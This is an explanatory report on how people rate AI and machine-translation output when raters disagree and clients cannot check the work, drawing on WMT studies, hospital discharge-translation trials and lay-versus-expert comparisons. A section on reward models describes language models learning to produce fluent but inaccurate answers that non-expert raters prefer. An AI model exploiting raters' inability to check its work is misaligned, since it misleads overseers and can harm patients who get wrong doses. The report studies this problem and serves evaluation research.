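# Human evaluation of AI output when raters disagree and clients lack expertise

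## Why judging output you cannot check is hard

Human evaluation of artificial intelligence means asking people to judge a system's output, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. Developers use these judgements to decide whether a new version improves on the old one, and buyers use them to choose between products. Companies that build large language models such as ChatGPT also train their models on these judgements. They are hard to use because raters often disagree and the person who needs the result often cannot check it. Machine translation has had both problems since the 1960s. A person who needs a translation usually cannot read one of the two languages, so they cannot check it against the original.

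Suppose a hospital sends children home with written care instructions. Some families read only Somali, which nobody on the staff can read. Two companies each offer the hospital a translation system. Both systems produce pages that look like Somali, but a doctor comparing them cannot tell which system translated the dose correctly.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes how Seattle Children's Hospital made a similar choice, which was easier because it employs translators. The hospital considered two Microsoft products, a neural machine translation system, built only to translate, and a large language model. The language services team looked at two discharge instructions in each of four languages and preferred the translation system. So did the informatics leaders, who feared that a language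 model would make things up. The researchers then compared the chosen system with professional translators in a much larger trial, using 148 passages from 34 instructions. In Spanish, 7% of both the machine and the professional translations contained an error that could affect a child's care. In Somali, the figure was 92% for the machine and 13% for the professionals. Examples of serious errors include a nasogastric tube (a feeding tube through the nose) translated as a test tube, and a warning to expect changes in "sensation" after surgery translated as "changes in poetry".

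The small comparison produced a winner but did not establish that it was fit for use in Somali. Because the larger trial left out the language model, it did not show whether the hospital had picked the better of the two. US federal rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) require a qualified human translator to review machine translation of health documents when accuracy is essential. That protects patients, but a hospital with no Somali readers depends on a reviewer whose Somali it cannot check either.

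### The terms, and two ways for a measurement to fail

The hospital is the *client*, the person or organisation that must act on an evaluation but cannot judge the output unaided. A *rater* is anyone who judges outputs, whether a crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks online), a researcher or a professional in the field. The Seattle raters were professional translators. A *system* is whatever produced the output, including the human translators whose work the Seattle researchers entered for comparison. A *segment* is the unit that receives one rating, which in Seattle was a passage of about 30 to 80 words. The *protocol* is what raters see, what they do and how their answers become scores. The Seattle raters saw the complete English instruction for context, then each English segment beside its translation, with no sign of who or what had translated it. They rated each translation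 from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of any errors.

A measurement is *reliable* if other raters, or the same raters a week later, would get much the same result. The Seattle study had two raters per language, who practised together and then divided the segments between them. The same person scored both versions of each instruction, so a harsh rater would not put one version at a disadvantage. But only one person scored each segment in the main trial, so the scores could not be checked against a second rater's. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had one translator per language judge how ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translated four instructions. The Vietnamese translator marked no translation as potentially harmful. In Seattle, 41% of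 the machine's Vietnamese segments had an error that could affect care. The two studies used different systems, texts, raters and definitions of harm, and a client who reads both cannot tell which of these explains the different results.

*Validity* is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, which is separate from whether it is reliable. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports a January 1994 test of three automatic Japanese–English translation systems by the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Readers answered multiple-choice questions about each translated text, judged how far its sentences read like good English, and judged how much of the information in a professional translation they could find in it. LINGSTAT came top on the questions, with about 51% of answers correct against 39% for the lowest system, but bottom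 on the other two measures. A client who wanted readers to grasp what an article was about would have chosen LINGSTAT, while one who wanted better English would have chosen NEC's system. The two clients would have needed different measures even if all three were perfectly reliable.

Reliability is easier to pursue than validity, because anyone can count how often raters agree. *What is a Better Translation?* (Koehn, 2011) looks back on six years of running evaluations and lists "correct" and "consistent" among the goals for a measure, which are close to validity and reliability. Koehn writes that consistency had been the main guide in designing the human evaluations, and that it was very hard even to assess whether they corresponded to "some mythical notion of translation quality."

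### No answer key

A translation can't be marked against a list of right answers the way an arithmetic test can. Koehn shows a short Chinese sentence that ten translators put into English in ten different ways, and calls the example very typical.

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to count the correct translations of a sentence. Their annotators took 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, about 24 words long on average, and wrote English equivalents for each phrase ("prime minister", "PM", "head of government"), which they then combined into longer phrases and whole sentences. A sentence with ten slots and ten ways to fill each one has ten billion versions. When all the annotators' work was pooled, the median Arabic sentence had about 200 billion English versions and the median Chinese sentence about 850 billion. Even these sets missed many translations that people had made independently.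 Turning such a translation into its closest match in the set would have taken edits amounting to 19% of the match's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of these edits were minor, such as an optional "the".

Good translations of the same text can differ widely from each other, so an output's distance from one professional translation is an unreliable measure of its quality. Many *automatic metrics*, programs that score output in place of a human rater, measure this distance. Dreyer and Marcu scored translations from Chinese with a metric that counts edits, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the worst score. Human translations averaged 54 when compared with a single other human translation, and machine translations averaged 72. Koehn reports that human translations scored barely higher than machine output, if at all, on BLEU, the most widely used metric of the time, although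 the human translations were better.

Without an answer key, someone has to read the output and form an opinion. That opinion can't serve as an answer key either, since some of Koehn's raters accepted only about 60% of professional translations as correct.

### Sixty years of asking people

A 1966 report by ALPAC, a US advisory committee, ended substantial American funding of machine translation research for about twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*. An appendix to the report, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), describes how raters scored sentences for intelligibility and, separately, for fidelity to the original. The ARPA evaluations of the 1990s first used panels of professional translators, but the panels were hard to assemble and harder to bring to a consensus. Readers of English replaced them, rating adequacy (how much of the meaning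 survives) and fluency. The yearly campaign now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) added human ratings of adequacy and fluency in 2006, for six language pairs (Koehn and Monz, 2006, *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*). According to Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, WMT's official method from 2008 to 2016 was ranking, in which raters put several translations of a sentence in order, and from 2017 it was *direct assessment* (DA), in which they score each output from 0 to 100. In the 2020s the field moved towards marking errors. Freitag and colleagues argued for *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), an older framework in which raters mark each error with a type and a severity and a formula computes the score. *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), cited in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation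 Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), dates from the ninth WMT and has raters mark errors as minor or major, then add a score from 0 to 100.

### How a rater's judgement gets into a language model

For most of this history, a bad rating could at worst produce a wrong ranking, but ratings now also shape the systems themselves. A language model first learns to continue text, mostly from the internet, which alone does not make it helpful or truthful. Its developer then collects human feedback on its answers. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) surveys the ways of doing so.

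In one example, a user asks a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model writes one answer that starts with the people who went there and another that starts with the fact that the moon is a satellite. A rater reads both and prefers the first. The request, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one item of *preference data*.

Training requires scores for far more answers than people can read, so the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict from the preference data which answers raters will prefer. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a numerical score. The last stage is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fernandes and colleagues define h(x, y)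 as the score a person would give to answer y on request x, and M(x) as the model's answer to x. The aim of training is to find the version of M that maximizes the average of h(x, M(x)) over many requests. In practice, developers use the reward model's score in place of h. Fernandes and colleagues concede that h is itself a simplification, since two people may give contradictory feedback on the same answer and a single function may be unable to represent both.

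Human judgment enters training when a rater chooses between two answers, and the later stages extend that choice to cases no rater has seen. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about a child's medicine. One gives the right dose but is clumsily written, while the other reads smoothly and gives the wrong dose. A rater who cannot check the dose may well pick the second. That choice is recorded in the same way as an informed one, and the reward model learns from both alike. The developer may know no more about paediatric doses than the rater does, which makes the developer a client who cannot check the work.

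*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) argues that when a protocol collapses many qualities into one preference, raters put fluency ahead of accuracy, and models trained on their ratings do the same. It argues that this has already happened on a large scale. Earlier studies of raters provide direct evidence that they favor fluency. The effect on models is harder to establish, because a model trained on a vast amount of fluent prose might write fluent falsehoods without any influence from raters.

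### Translation as a precedent

Saphra and colleagues make the most direct case that language-model researchers should study the history of machine translation. They title one of its lessons "There is no gold standard". Translation competitions had turned to human judgement as the most trustworthy way to choose a winner, but by 2011 critics were pointing out that the judgements were too inconsistent to rank entries fairly. Developers of language models later adopted similar methods, asking raters to order outputs from best to worst with little guidance on what "best" meant.

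Translation is especially useful here because researchers have repeatedly rated the same outputs in more than one way, so any change in the result must come from the evaluation. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, took translations that a panel of professional translators had already judged, at 26 minutes a passage, and gave them to nine people who knew only English. These raters needed 11 minutes for adequacy and 4 for fluency, and the systems came out in a similar order, with occasional swaps. Freitag and colleagues got a much less reassuring result with newer and better systems. They had professionals mark the errors in ten sets of English–German translations from WMT 2020, three of them by human translators. One of the human translations, ranked last by WMT's own scores, came third in the professionals' ranking, behind the other two human translations.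 Freitag and colleagues published their ratings, which cover more than 100,000 segments in two language pairs, so anyone can reanalyse them.

In ALPAC's experiment, some machine-translated sentences scored above some human ones, even though every human translation was better on average. ALPAC concluded that a reliable comparison needs a fairly large sample of sentences and at least three or four raters. Sixty years later, hospitals have little excuse for still comparing systems on two or four documents, with one translator per language in Wu and colleagues' case.

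The comparison is weaker in one important respect, because a translation can be checked against a source text. A rater who reads both languages can see that "nasogastric tube" appears in the English but not in the Somali. If a parent instead asks a chatbot what to watch for after surgery, no document lists what the answer should contain, so a rater needs medical knowledge to notice a missing warning. Saphra and colleagues add that open-ended text must meet more standards than fluency and faithfulness, among them informativeness and coherence, and that it often deals with social or political questions on which people disagree. Raters who want different things from an answer have no original to consult, as translators do when they disagree about a sentence.

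Some AI output is easier to check than a translation. For example, a program can check the final answer to a mathematical word problem. Advice, explanations and arguments are harder to judge than translations because raters have no source text to compare them with, so the difficulties that persisted in judging translations are unlikely to disappear. It is less certain that the remedies used for translation will carry over. Error marking in particular requires raters to be able to say what a correct output would have conveyed, and for an open-ended answer someone must decide that before the marking can begin.

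## Choosing the raters: crowd workers, users or professionals

Crowd workers are cheap and easy to recruit in large numbers. Professionals cost more and are harder to find, but they can spot mistakes that other people miss. The users who will read the output know whether they find it clear, but often not whether it is right. For years WMT used the raters it could afford. In 2019 crowd workers supplied about two thirds of its judgements and machine translation researchers the rest, according to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020). Only about half of the crowd's judgements came from workers who had passed the quality checks.

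### The same translations, four sets of ratings

Freitag and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters by having new groups judge translations that WMT had already ranked. They used 1,418 segments translated by the ten English–German systems already described and 2,000 segments translated by ten Chinese–English systems, two of them human. WMT's own raters, who had scored the output from 0 to 100, were 100 researchers and translators for English–German and 115 crowd workers for Chinese–English.

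Freitag and colleagues then collected three more sets of ratings. Crowd workers, 276 for German and 70 for Chinese, scored segments from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Six professional translators in each language pair used the same scale, and another six marked errors under MQM. Each segment got one rating from the crowd and three from each group of professionals. The table gives the ranks of six translations, where 1 is best.

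| Translation | WMT's raters, 0–100 | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | |
| Human-P (human, paraphrased) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Online-B (machine) | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Chinese–English** | | | | |
| Human-B (human) | 9 of 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| DiDi_NLP (machine) | 2 of 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
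| THUNLP (machine) | 8 of 9 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, whereas WMT's raters had ranked a human translation last in each pair. The German one, Human-P, was an existing human translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures.

For Chinese–English, WMT's scores correlated negatively with the professionals' error-based scores, so translations that did well at WMT tended to have more errors. The correlation is negative only because of Human-B. Among the eight machine systems, the two evaluations put 18 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order, slightly more than the 14 expected from guessing. WMT's ranking would have slightly helped a client choosing between two of these machines, but it would have badly misled one deciding whether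 to replace a human translator. DiDi_NLP ranked second at WMT and ninth with the professionals, but it was not far behind the best machine system. The professionals gave it 5.48 error points per segment, against 5.03 for the best machine system and 3.62 for Human-B.

### How much of the difference is expertise?

WMT's evaluation differed from the professionals' in procedure as well as raters, so the reversals alone don't prove that professionals rate better. The other two sets of ratings help separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the raters.

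When the raters were professionals, the rating procedure made little difference to the ranking. Ten systems make 45 pairs. Professionals using the simple 0–6 scale ranked only one German pair in the opposite order from professionals marking errors, and they left one Chinese pair tied. Error marking did separate some systems that had scored nearly the same on the scale, which matters to a developer comparing two versions of one system.

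For Chinese, changing the raters while keeping the scale made a large difference. The crowd workers agreed with the professionals' error marking on only 27 of the 45 pairs, and they ranked one machine system, THUNLP, above both human translations. But for German, the crowd workers agreed on 41 of the 45 pairs, compared with 29 for WMT's researchers and translators.

Freitag and colleagues explain Human-P's last place by suggesting that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easy to rate. A rater can check a literal translation against the original phrase by phrase, but has to understand a freer one as a whole to tell whether it is correct. The crowd workers did rank Human-P below two machine systems, as this explanation would predict. However, WMT's researchers and translators were the ones who ranked it last, which fits the explanation less well. Some of the reversal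 may be due to chance, because WMT's ratings were sparse, with fewer than one for every two segments surviving quality control, and WMT did not rate the same documents for every system.

For Chinese–English, WMT's crowd workers did not see the Chinese text. They compared each output with a *reference translation*, an English version by a human translator, but even a good translation may differ from the reference. Freitag and colleagues' crowd workers did see the Chinese, and they ranked DiDi_NLP ninth, as the professionals did. DiDi_NLP's second place at WMT was therefore probably due more to the procedure than to the raters' lack of training.

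The effect of expertise is clearest in the size of the scores. On the 0–6 scale, the German crowd workers and the professionals gave the best human translation similar scores, 5.31 and 5.16. But the crowd workers gave the best machine translation 5.11, while the professionals gave it 3.95.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2017 comparison by Castilho and others, covering 11 languages, that had already found the same leniency. In every language pair, crowd workers gave machine translation higher marks for fluency and adequacy than professional translators did, and they changed very little when they could correct it. Castilho explained that people without training in translation may not notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable than another. They tend to accept a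 sentence that is hard to fix.

Läubli and colleagues also ran a small experiment using translations behind a disputed 2018 claim that a machine had matched human translators. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese ranked one human and two machine translations of 299 sentences. Both groups put the human translation first and the weaker machine a long way last. On a score computed from the rankings, the human translation led the better machine by 1.05 points among the translators. Among the researchers it led by only 0.38, too little to rule out chance, even though they had supplied more of the judgements. The researchers also agreed with each other less. With only five raters, one or two lenient people could have produced much of this gap between the groups. Still, the result fits the larger study, in that only the translators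 reliably distinguished the better machine's work from a professional's.

WMT has since revised its procedures to prioritize professional translators over crowd workers, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), though the field still has no consensus on how best to evaluate a translation.

### When cheap raters are good enough

The obvious argument for non-experts is that they cost less. In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) paid a total of $9.75 to repeat part of WMT's 2008 evaluation on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Eleven systems had translated German news into English. Workers saw a German sentence, a professional English translation and the translations from five of the systems, and ranked those five from best to worst. Five workers completed each of 200 such ranking tasks.

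Callison-Burch then compared the translations in pairs and counted how often the workers agreed with WMT's raters on which was better, or that the two were level. Workers guessing at random would have agreed a third of the time. A single worker agreed 41% of the time. Combining five workers' votes into one ranking raised agreement to 53%. Giving more weight to the more dependable workers raised it to about 58%, which is how often WMT's raters agreed with each other.

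Callison-Burch identified dependable workers either by checking their first ten judgements against WMT's or by measuring how often they agreed with the rest of the crowd. The two methods worked about equally well, so a client with no expert judgements could have used the second. Filtering was necessary because the worker who completed the most screens agreed with WMT's raters about as often as someone clicking at random. When Callison-Burch asked for translations instead of ratings, many workers pasted in the output of an online translation system.

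Goto, Lin and Ishida (2014) compared crowd workers with professional evaluators. The workers' average scores matched the professionals' well, and the results suggested that a crowd could pick the best of several translation systems from only ten source sentences.

These results are weaker evidence for using crowd workers today than they seem. Callison-Burch's experts built translation systems but were not translators, so the crowd workers had only matched other non-translators. Läubli and colleagues add that such studies used older systems, whose mistakes were easier to see.

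Voting cancels mistakes that differ from one worker to the next, such as careless clicks, but not mistakes that workers share. Hiring more or better workers would not change that. If five workers all miss a mistranslated dose, their vote is unanimous and wrong. If only a few workers notice the error, weighting workers by their agreement with the crowd can do harm, because it gives those few less weight. Adding raters therefore makes a measurement more reliable but not more valid.

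### Crowd workers and teachers reading stories

Stories have no source text, so rating them is closer to rating a chatbot's answers. For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) collected the opening passages of 200 stories by human writers on Reddit and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write 200 passages from the same prompts. Many of GPT-2's stories soon strayed from the prompt. Raters scored each passage from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how much they liked it. Three crowd workers rated each passage, and three English teachers rated all 400.

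The crowd workers could hardly tell the human stories from GPT-2's. The researchers had new workers rate the human stories on each of three days, and the average relevance scores were 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46. GPT-2's stories scored 3.44. Someone who had run the test only on the third day would have concluded that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did. The teachers gave the human stories 3.82 for relevance and GPT-2's 2.54. They also found the human stories more coherent and likable, but rated the grammar of both about equally.

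Many of the crowd workers had barely read the stories. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions and removed workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, which discarded 42% of the ratings on average. According to Amazon's records, one worker had spent an average of six minutes on each story, but the true median was 13 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on a GPT-2 story, partly because they were trying to work out what the author had meant.

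The teachers had another advantage besides training. They had rated all 200 human stories a week before they saw any of GPT-2's, so they knew what a good story in the set looked like, while each crowd worker in the first tests saw only one kind. When the researchers showed new crowd workers a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, the workers scored GPT-2's clearly lower for coherence, relevance and likability. The gaps were about two thirds the size of the teachers', so a good part of the teachers' apparent expertise came from having something to compare with.

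Using crowd workers saved little money. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers and $187.50 with the teachers, whom the researchers knew personally. Certified teachers from a freelance website cost $262.50 and also rated the human stories higher. Doctors and lawyers would cost far more, but a client can't know whether experts are affordable without asking for a price.

### Lay and expert readers of language models

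Any careful reader could see GPT-2's failings. Current models write fluently and usually stay on topic, so spotting their remaining faults more often takes specialist knowledge.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied emotional support from GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model. The model replied to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, answering each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The study examined *endorsement*, which means accepting the user's account of why something happened or who is to blame. If someone writes that their sister missed their birthday out of spite, "that must have hurt" offers comfort, while "she obviously doesn't respect you" endorses their account. The replies written as a friend endorsed more than those written as a therapist, and they offered fewer other ways of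 seeing the situation.

Ninety-four American adults rated 90 replies, with about three people rating each reply, and two clinically trained raters independently coded 60 of the replies. The trained raters both marked 30 instances of endorsement. The lay raters, by majority, caught 18 of these, although their instructions told them what to look for. They did much better with comfort, catching 86% of the instances. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, so a developer who relied on helpfulness ratings would not have learned that the two behaved differently.

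The trained raters agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement, so they are an imperfect standard. But the 30 instances were clear enough for both trained raters to mark, and the lay raters still missed 12 of them. The lay raters also were not in the position of users, because they were reading about other people's troubles. Someone in distress might be even less likely to notice that a reply was taking their side, though the study did not test this.

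Medicine has the most comparisons of lay and expert raters, though many are small. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* (2025), ten patients found all of ChatGPT's answers trustworthy, even though experts scored the answers' accuracy lower in one scenario (an average of 3.7) than in two others (4.3).

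Lay and expert ratings can also move in opposite directions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from three chatbots. The laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored them higher for accuracy and completeness. With Google's Gemini, laypeople trusted the more accurate answers more. The groups are too small to conclude much from about either product, but a reward model trained on lay ratings alone might learn to favor answers that are easy to understand over complete ones.

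Patients do not always rate chatbots favorably. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), a panel of patients rated replies from a chatbot and from physicians to people with cancer. On general patient education, the panel found no significant difference in completeness or trustworthiness. On medical decisions, 49% of the panel's ratings of the chatbot's replies were only slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy at all, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies.

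In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), beginner, advanced and expert evaluators each compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to questions about medicines in 70 cases. At every level, they preferred the physicians' answers in at least 68 cases, but they agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors. The expert evaluation found errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced in 23. The expert evaluation also found errors in 12 of the physicians' answers, against 4 for the beginner. Any of the evaluators could have told a client which source was better, but each level would have given a different estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong.

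Similarly, *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that programmers with one year of experience rated language models' explanations of code faults higher on all five dimensions than those with three years did. The beginners also rated open-source and closed-source models almost alike, while the more experienced programmers distinguished more sharply between the models, especially on how concise and relevant the explanations were. The paper takes the beginners' high ratings as evidence that the explanations have educational value, but that doesn't follow, because beginners are the least able to tell when an explanation is wrong. Testing whether they could fix more faults after reading the explanations would provide better evidence.

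Professional knowledge does not help much if the professional only skims. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. At first glance, even the exam's jury found the judgments formally correct and well written. On closer marking, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. The jury had to check the provisions that each judgment relied on, and a client who hires experts needs to pay for the time this takes.

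### Matching the raters to the question

Lay people are the right raters when the client wants to measure their own reaction, such as whether a page reassures a frightened parent, which a doctor cannot judge for them. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025) divides the work partly on this basis. GPT-4o and two specialists in weight-loss surgery answered 200 patients' questions. Another specialist, who did not know who had written each answer, judged accuracy, while 189 patients judged clarity and empathy. The patients preferred the model's answers 65% of the time and the specialists' 19% of the time. They also rated completeness, giving the model 4.5 and the specialists 3.4. But patients can only judge whether an answer dealt with everything they had thought to ask, not whether it left out a warning they had never heard of. The model's answers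 were also more than twice as long, which may have made them look complete.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that crowd workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content. It also cites a recommendation that experts judge whether a text is useful or repetitive, and that crowd workers rate other qualities, with care. Raters may need to know the subject to judge whether an answer is useful, even though the question can sound like it asks only for their reaction.

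A workable rule is to choose raters who would notice the failure that matters most to the client. If the failure is that readers get confused or give up, the raters should be people like those readers. If it is a wrong dose, a misread contract or a bug, they should be people who could do the work themselves, with the source in front of them and enough time to check it. When the systems differ greatly, cheaper raters will often find the better one. A client can test this by having cheaper and expert raters rate the same small sample, then comparing how each group ranks the systems and how large a gap it finds between them. The client needs to repeat the test when the systems improve, because the remaining errors will be harder to see.

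The hospital choosing a Somali translation system should ask Somali-speaking parents whether the instructions are clear and medical translators whether they are correct. It should keep the two results separate, because if they were averaged, a high score for clarity could hide a wrong dose.

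## What raters are shown and asked to do

Once the hospital has found its medical translators, it has to decide what to ask of them. They could score a translation out of five, pick the better of two versions, or list the mistakes, and the choice of method can change which system comes out ahead. Machine translation researchers have used all of these methods, usually turning to a new one because the last had disappointed them.

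### Scales and rankings

In 2006 WMT asked participants in its competition to give each translation a mark out of five for fluency and another for adequacy. With separate marks, a developer can see whether a system writes bad English or loses the meaning. But one rater may give a 3 to a sentence that another would give a 4, which is a large difference on a five-point scale. The two marks also tended to rise and fall together, as Freitag and colleagues recount, and WMT's later scores concentrated on adequacy.

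Ranking came next, and it does not require raters to agree on what a 3 means. But a ranking has a winner even when every translation is dangerous, and it does not show how far ahead the winner is. Whole documents are also hard to rank, because the rater has to keep every system's version in mind. If raters see only some of the systems at a time, a system that happens to appear beside strong ones looks worse than it is, and researchers need a statistical model to correct for this.

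In 2017, WMT replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which raters again score one translation at a time, but from 0 to 100. Earlier research by Graham and others had suggested that people rate more consistently on such a fine scale than on a five-point one. Because some raters are harsher than others, WMT standardises the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores.

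An average on this scale should show how far apart systems are as well as their order, but in practice the differences could be tiny. In the 2020 Chinese–English evaluation, the eight machine systems that professionals later re-rated all had raw averages between 76.5 and 78.0. DeepMind's system had the highest raw average of the eight but dropped to sixth after standardisation. A client would also struggle to act on a score of 77, because it does not show whether the translation is good enough to give to a parent.

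Freitag and colleagues had raters score translations on a 0–6 scale, with the rest of the document visible. Every other number on the scale has a description. A 4, for example, means that the translation keeps most of the meaning and has few grammar mistakes, and a 2 means that it misses significant parts. These descriptions make the numbers easier to interpret, but they combine meaning and grammar in one score. A rater could reasonably give a 4 to a grammatically flawless sentence with the wrong dose, because it keeps most of the meaning, and also to a sentence with the right dose and a couple of grammar mistakes.

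### Marking errors

Under MQM, raters mark errors by category and severity instead of giving a score. The categories include accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, and the severities are major, minor and neutral. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a personal opinion. A rater who finds more than five errors in a segment marks only the five worst, which keeps long segments from dominating. If a segment is too garbled for the rater to identify separate errors, the rater marks all of it as a "non-translation".

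A formula then computes the segment's score:

score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

A non-translation scores 25, as much as five major errors, and neutral marks score 0. Lower scores are better, and a total of 0 means the rater found nothing wrong. When several people rate a segment, its score is the average of their scores.

In an invented example, a German hospital writes "Geben Sie Ihrem Kind zweimal täglich 5 ml nach dem Essen. Rufen Sie uns an, wenn das Fieber länger als drei Tage anhält." (Give your child 5 ml twice a day after meals. Call us if the fever lasts more than three days.) A system translates it as "Give your child 5 ml twice a day before meals. Call us when the fever lasts more than three days", with no full stop at the end. The rater marks "before" as a major accuracy error (5 points), "when" as a minor error because it suggests that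 the fever will last (1 point), and the missing full stop as a minor punctuation error (0.1). The segment scores 6.1. If a second rater marks only the other two errors and not "when", that rater's score is 5.1 and the segment's average is 5.6.

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for a major error on statistical grounds, not from a study of harm. They tried weights from 1 to 10 and recalculated the ranking on many random samples of the data. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and separating the systems. The MQM standard recommends 10. Freitag and colleagues also dropped the "critical" level that many versions of MQM place above major, because what counts as critical often depends on the context. That was reasonable for a general test of news translation, but a hospital knows how its translations will be used. Without the critical level, the "before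 meals" error and a tenfold overdose both count for 5 points.

The weight given to major errors can decide which system wins. Suppose raters find 20 major and 60 minor errors in system A's translations, and 10 major and 120 minor errors in system B's. System A wins if a major error counts as five minor ones (160 penalty points against 170), but system B wins if it counts as ten (220 against 260).

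| Weight of a major error | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 170 | A |
| 6 | 180 | 180 | Tie |
| 10 | 260 | 220 | B |

The raters saw the same errors throughout. A client who fears major errors should choose B, and one who mostly wants pages that need little tidying might choose A. More ratings wouldn't settle this, because the two clients agree on what the systems did but disagree about what matters.

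Weights matter most when systems have similar scores. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English results, Tencent's system scored 5.19 and OPPO's 5.20. Doubling the points for major errors would put OPPO narrowly ahead, but every human translation would still be well ahead of every machine translation in both language pairs. A client should therefore ask for the number of errors at each severity as well as the final score, so that it can apply its own weights. It should choose them before it knows which system they would help.

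### Quality that is not the absence of error

The best possible MQM score is 0, so a brilliant translation can score no better than a merely correct one. This hardly matters for care instructions, but it matters a great deal for a nursery rhyme. A version that keeps the sense but loses the rhythm may contain nothing a rater would highlight, and so score better than a livelier version with one small slip.

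Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, compared ways of rating human and machine translations of literature. When raters picked the best and worst translations, they mostly preferred the human ones. When they marked errors instead, the human translations often did not score higher. Raters choosing the best passage can consider voice and rhythm, which get no credit in a list of errors. But their choice doesn't record their reasons, and they may overlook a change in meaning if the prose is good.

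ESA partly combines the two approaches, since raters both mark errors and give an overall score. A rater who finds a passage correct but lifeless can lower the score without inventing an error. Skipping MQM's error categories also saves time. But no formula connects the marks to the score, so two raters can highlight the same single error and then give 90 and 60. Without categories, a developer also cannot tell whether the system needs better terminology or better grammar.

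ESA has become WMT's main method. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for most of the human-rated language pairs and MQM for two.

An evaluation's results depend heavily on how the organisers run it, so naming the protocol does not fully describe the evaluation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA ratings of eight systems with new ratings of the same sample. WMT's ratings divided the systems into only two reliably different groups, one of which contained seven of the eight. New raters using ESA separated the systems into six groups, and a new protocol called RATE separated them into seven. In a second comparison, WMT's ratings produced four groups, the new ESA ratings five, and RATE eight.

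More groups mean a more sensitive measurement, but they do not prove that the ranking is right. Different protocols and measures ranked the systems differently, which made it hard to say which was best. On measures of accuracy, some machine translations scored higher than the human reference.

### One translation at a time, or several

A rater who reviews translations one at a time may catch a mistake in one system's output and miss the same mistake in another's an hour later. Showing the rater both outputs together should prevent this.

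Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three ways of judging news translated from Chinese into English and from English into German. They paired translation systems of similar quality, which are the hardest to tell apart. The same three professional translators judged each translation in all three ways. They marked errors with the translation shown alone, marked errors with it shown beside the other system's translation, and chose the better of the two on a five-point scale without marking errors.

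Each rater marked errors much more consistently when shown two systems' translations side by side. When raters saw one translation at a time, they highlighted an error that both systems had made in the same way only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. Side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Raters also became more consistent across systems they had not seen together, perhaps because the comparisons had given them a clearer idea of what counts as an error.

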